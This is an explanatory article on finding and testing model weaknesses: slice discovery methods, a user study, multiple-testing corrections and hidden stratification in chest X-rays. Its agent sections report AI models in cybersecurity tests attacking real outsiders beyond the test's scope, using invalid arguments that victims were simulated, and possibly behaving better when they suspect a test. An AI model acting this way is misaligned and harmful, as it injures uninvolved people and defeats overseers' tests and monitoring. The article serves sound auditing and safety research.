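The discovery rate is the share of a model's true weaknesses that a method's slices cover, and the false discovery rate is the share of the method's slices that match no true weakness. The paper that used these measures also proposed PlaneSpot, which compresses the network's last layer to two dimensions before grouping and often matched or beat earlier methods. Weaknesses are probably harder to find in practice than in these tests, because a model that struggles with signs in snow may still detect half of them.

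Plumb and colleagues also describe how a slice can mislead an auditor even when all the images in it are similar. Suppose a model recognises 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and an auditor who sees only these failures will conclude that the model can't recognise zebras when people are present.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

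Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices help people form correct hypotheses. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed 15 computer science students the 20 top-ranked pictures from each of several slices. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of errors, and the students didn't know which. For each slice, the students described a kind of picture they thought the model did badly on, producing 180 hypotheses.

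The researchers then searched for pictures that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to test 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the pictures | Pictures fitting the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
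|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Participants found significantly more fitting pictures in Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices than among random errors, but only Domino's slices led to significantly more correct hypotheses. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. PlaneSpot's result shows that a good score on artificial pictures doesn't guarantee that people will learn much from a method's slices.

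A hypothesis was no more likely to be correct if it fitted most of the pictures. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot. The zebra example explains how this can happen. Auditors therefore shouldn't treat a coherent group of failures as confirmation of a hypothesis. Some participants asked to see more pictures from outside the slice, which would have let them check their hypotheses.

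Three people saw each slice. All three described the same group for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Everyone described one slice as "broccoli on pizza", but a single reviewer will often overlook a plausible alternative. The study used students and everyday objects, so specialists reviewing their own data might agree more. It also left out 44 hypotheses with too few matching pictures, which may include the rarest kinds of failure.

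Newer methods use models to do more of the describing and checking. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from hypotheses about why a model fails and uses a model that interprets both images and text to tie them to particular regions of an image. It also provides a benchmark of real rather than artificial failures, grouped by experts. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a classifier that predicts named concepts before it predicts the class. This can separate failures where the classifier got a concept wrong from failures on rare combinations of concepts it got right, but someone has to train such a classifier first. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, because "wrong" is hard to define for generated text. The auditor still has to test each description on new cases, whether a person or a model wrote it.

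### Testing many explanations at once

An auditor who tries enough explanations will find one that seems to work. If 20 independent features have no connection to a model's errors and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a method called JANUS to allow for this. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, 160 questions that required it to find a code in linked tables. It failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS checks such differences against decoys. To make a decoy, it takes a real feature of the questions and shuffles which questions have it, leaving the model's errors in place. Any difference in error rate between questions with and without the decoy is then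 due to chance.

For a given cut-off,

estimated share of false findings = (L ÷ K) × D ÷ R

There are L real features and K decoys. Of these, R real features and D decoys have a difference that reaches the cut-off. With 10 real features and 200 decoys, if 6 real features and 4 decoys reach the cut-off, the estimate is (10 ÷ 200) × (4 ÷ 6), or 3.3%. The program uses the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then rechecks the real features that reach this cut-off on questions it has set aside, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

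JANUS confirmed six features, but five of them involved long chains of lookups. An auditor should report those as one weakness, since the same failures support all five. A standard correction for multiple tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, found the same six at the same 10% setting. It also raised fewer false alarms when the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, confirming something in about 1.5% of trials, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS. Most auditors can therefore use the standard correction, as long as they keep the check on separate data.

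JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, but that is weak evidence that the model has no particular weakness there. In simulations with the same sample sizes, it detected a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a difference had to be 36 to 47 points.

Testing one claim chosen in advance is easier but still takes a lot of data. An auditor needs nearly 400 new cases with the feature and as many without it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% failure rate from a 40% one. This is another reason to drop weak explanations before collecting new cases.

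### Groups hidden within a diagnosis

In medicine, a single label can cover patients whose images look very different. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest drain, a tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the models learned to rely on the drain. The models often failed on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapse can be life-threatening. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in 2019, because the labels record the diagnosis but not the groups within it.

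Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain and 200 don't, and a model detects 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. It detects 86% overall, but in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, it would detect only half. Comparing the failures with the successes exposes this, since 71% of the missed patients have no drain, compared with 12% of the detected ones.

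Reliance on a misleading clue is only one reason a model may do poorly on a hidden group. Eyuboglu and colleagues also built test cases in which the group was rare in the training data, and others in which its labels were wrong more often. An auditor needs to know which cause applies, because collecting more X-rays won't help if their labels have the same errors.

Liu and colleagues proposed the medical algorithmic audit in 2022. Before collecting any failures, clinicians and developers consider which errors a system could make in its clinical task, which parts of the system could cause them, and what would happen to the patient. They then look for patterns in actual errors, measure performance in subgroups, and try inputs meant to make the system fail.

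Starting with the clinical task has two advantages over only grouping failures. A doctor who knows that drains are inserted after diagnosis can name untreated patients as a group to test, without waiting for a program to find them. An auditor who tests a few groups named in advance is also less likely to make a chance finding than one who searches hundreds. But clinicians may not anticipate every weakness, so the open search through errors is still necessary.

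### Replaying an agent's failure

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on chest drains would ideally show it the same X-ray with only the drain removed. Auditors can run a similar test on agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running programs and reading the results. An agent's transcript records each step and often its written reasoning. Auditors can restart the agent from a chosen point, change one piece of information, and see whether it still fails.

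The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. An obvious explanation is that it attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise.

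*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from there, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

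After about four additions, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still attacked in every run. If a mistake about the maintainer had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the attacks. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the information about its training needed to check this.

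An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from every run. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise that the instruction sometimes failed, which is a serious problem when the target is a person. But the drop also helps locate the cause, because the prohibition changed the model's behaviour where evidence about the victim had not.

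A replay covers only one situation, so the researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four others in 0.3% to 8%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These results support the broader claim that several models from two companies sometimes attack outsiders during such tasks.

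The low rates are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. Newer Anthropic models cited harm or the limits of the task, but they also often identified the scenarios as tests of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore be safer, or they may behave better only when they identify a scenario as a possible test. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain too, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the responses it received as fabricated.

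### Explanations made up afterwards

A model's written reasoning can suggest a cause to test, but it doesn't establish one. In the replays where the models attacked, they considered possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5's arguments about the maintainer were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Such a file is evidence of that only if it is more common in projects run by AIs than in projects run by people who use AI assistants.

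Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers to direct questions. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable, and Mythos 5 used them most often. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think it probably comes from training to complete tasks. Their evidence is indirect, and a habit learned from many simulated exercises might produce the same one-sided mistakes.

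People can also come up with explanations. In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, Chai, Qi and colleagues showed online workers pictures that a model had misclassified, highlighting the areas that had most influenced the prediction. The workers named the misleading object and the one the model should have used. For a picture of an art studio misclassified as a museum, the misleading object was a leather bag and the useful one was a camera. The researchers then generated new pictures containing the useful objects and retrained the model on them.

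Accuracy rose from 86.75% to 89.92% with 1,500 selected pictures, but fell slightly, to 86.44%, with the same number of unselected ones. The workers' suggestions helped improve the model, but the gain doesn't prove that the leather bag caused the mistake. A more direct test would be to remove the bag from the picture and check whether the prediction changes.

### Failures missing from the collection

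All of these methods start from failures that someone has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed one. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, the company reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident there while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

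Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this selected. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is encouraging, but four cases can't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. Reviewing a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would help, though it could still miss a very rare failure.

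A search can't find failures in situations that the data don't include. If every X-ray of a collapsed lung in a hospital's collection also shows a drain, a model that relies on drains will make no mistakes that reveal the problem, and a slice discovery program will have no such mistakes to group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give developers a false sense of security, and recommend also testing models on accurately labelled, representative data. For collapsed lungs, that means obtaining X-rays taken before treatment.
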